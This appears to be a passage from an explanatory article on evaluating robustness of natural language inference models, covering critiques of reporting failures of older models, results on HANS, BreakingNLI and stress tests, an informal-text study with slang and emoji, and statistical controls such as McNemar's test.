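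Bowman also sampled ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. A reader who surveyed the field would compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of models about three years older. He suspected that this gap persists because researchers repeat successful results with each new generation of models but rarely retest the failures.

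Findings about early NLI models are still sometimes stated as if they applied to all models. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, summarizes HANS as showing that high word overlap leads models to predict entailment whatever the real relationship. That was nearly true of the models of early 2019, but GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, gets at least 64% of the non-entailed items right.

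Bowman's other complaint is about test sets made from a model's errors, such as ANLI. Some papers had cited low ANLI scores as evidence that language models ignore negation or can't handle numbers. But annotators often disagree for legitimate reasons, so one could build such a set even against a careful person, who would then score zero on it. He therefore considers absolute scores on these sets meaningless as measures of ability. That is right for the model whose errors were used to select the items and for its close relatives, but a little too strong for a model that had no part in the selection. Qwen3.8's 75% on ANLI, for example, does show that it can label many difficult items.

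He proposed that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test's makers set out to trick it or a similar model. He worried that a company that sees its system working well would have little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and might then ignore their warnings about real harms. He also thought that society would prepare badly for more capable systems if researchers understated what existing ones could do.

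There is still a good case for publishing failures of older models. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that an older model lets researchers check effects that others have already found. Some experiments, such as the 100 runs of BERT, are feasible only on small, open models. A fall in accuracy can also reveal something about a dataset that stays true when models improve, for example that SNLI contains few sentences that contrast one planet with another.

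Nor do all failures disappear. Zhou and colleagues trained these three models on SNLI and MNLI together:

| Accuracy (%), average of ten runs | ESIM | BERT base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 77.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| BreakingNLI | 78.5 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| HANS (guessing gives 50%) | 49.9 | 62.3 | 75.9 |
| Stress test, antonyms | 53.2 | 65.0 | 79.0 |
| Stress test, numerical reasoning | 21.0 | 39.0 | 61.3 |
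| Stress test, tautology in the hypothesis | 58.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 |

Accuracy rose by 40 points from ESIM to RoBERTa on the numerical test, but by only five on hypotheses with an added tautology. General progress between these models was a poor predictor of which failures would go away. It is therefore safer to test a newer model for an old weakness than to assume that the weakness has gone or that it remains.

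### High scores don't prove robustness

Stable accuracy doesn't prove that a model is robust, just as a fall doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. BERT did better on BreakingNLI than on MNLI, even though every BreakingNLI item has high word overlap and most are contradictions. It was usually right when the hypothesis contained a new word. But the same ten runs averaged 62.3% on HANS, where BERT was often wrong when the same words were put together differently. The BreakingNLI result therefore doesn't show that BERT had stopped relying on word overlap.

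A high score on BreakingNLI doesn't guarantee success even on other one-word replacements. The antonym stress test also swaps a word for its opposite, and BERT got only 65% of it right. Some of the difference between the two scores must come from bad labels, because people confirmed the label on 86% of the antonym items they checked. The rest may come from MNLI's longer and more varied sentences, or from WordNet antonyms that fit the context less well than BreakingNLI's carefully filtered pairs.

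KIM is a similar case. It lost only 5.1 points on BreakingNLI, far less than the other models of 2018. But when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it lost 25.5 points on average, about as much as the models without WordNet. The knowledge KIM took from WordNet covered relations between words, which BreakingNLI tests but which are only part of what the other datasets require.

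### Slang, emoji and missing cues

Robustness can also mean coping with unusual spelling or vocabulary, which is different from coping without cues. In April 2026 Aluguvelly rewrote SNLI and MNLI items in an informal style. Some changes used slang ("gonna", "homie"), some replaced words such as "man" or "running" with emoji, and some added a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. All were meant to leave the correct label unchanged.

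| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| ELECTRA-small with both remedies | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

The emoji and the fillers caused errors for different reasons. ELECTRA, a small pre-trained network, has no emoji in its vocabulary and replaces each one with an unknown-word marker. About 94% of the emoji items contained at least one marker, so the model never received part of the sentence. The fillers are in its vocabulary, but they don't occur in the NLI training data, and ELECTRA often treated them as a sign of contradiction. Converting emoji to words before input worked better than extra training on informal text (88.7% versus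 84.7%). For fillers, extra training worked better than deleting them (89.4% versus 82.4%). The last row of the table combines the two remedies.

The distinctions lost in converting words to emoji must account for very little of the fall in accuracy. "Man", "boy" and "guy" can all become the same picture, and Aluguvelly reports no human check of the new labels. Turning the emoji back into words doesn't restore these distinctions, because the program always picks the same word for a given picture, but ELECTRA still recovered to within half a point of its original accuracy on the restored text.

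On MNLI, the emoji lowered the accuracy of ELECTRA and RoBERTa by less than one point each. Aluguvelly credits MNLI's variety of genres for a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini. A simpler possibility is that MNLI contains fewer of the everyday words on the emoji list, which are common in captions about people and dogs.

These falls don't show whether a model relies on annotation artifacts. The informal versions still contain most of SNLI's usual cues, so a model could use those cues on every item and lose accuracy only because it can't process emoji. The remedies don't address artifacts either. ELECTRA with both remedies handles this informal text almost perfectly, but it learned the task from SNLI's pairs and could still have learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction.

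### Controls for a reported drop

Five controls would rule out most of the alternative explanations. The original papers on BreakingNLI and HANS reported some of them:

| Control | What it can reveal | BreakingNLI (2018) | HANS (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each label | A habit of giving one answer | By category of word, not by label | Yes |
| Score of a constant answer | A high score that needs no inference | Label counts given, but not the 87.4% score | 50% by design |
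| Human accuracy on both sets | Harder items or bad labels | 87.7% on SNLI, 94.1% on BreakingNLI | 92% on MNLI, 76% on HANS |
| Several training runs | Luck | Single scores | Single scores, then 100 runs in a later paper |
| A paired original for each item | Which answers the edit changed | No | No, though it has templates for both labels |

Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that their test set is skewed towards contradiction. Readers can easily miss the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, unless it appears beside the models' scores.

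Paired originals also make the statistics more precise. If $b$ items go from right to wrong after an edit and $c$ go from wrong to right, McNemar's test uses only those items:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

In McNemar's test with continuity correction, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the edit made no difference overall. Suppose accuracy on 100 pairs falls from 80% to 60%. If 20 answers became wrong and none became right, the value is 18.1. If 40 became wrong and 20 became right, it is 6.0. In the second case, a researcher should look at the 20 items that became right before attributing the fall to a missing cue. Aluguvelly used this test to compare models on identical items, which was possible because he had fixed all the altered items before training any model.
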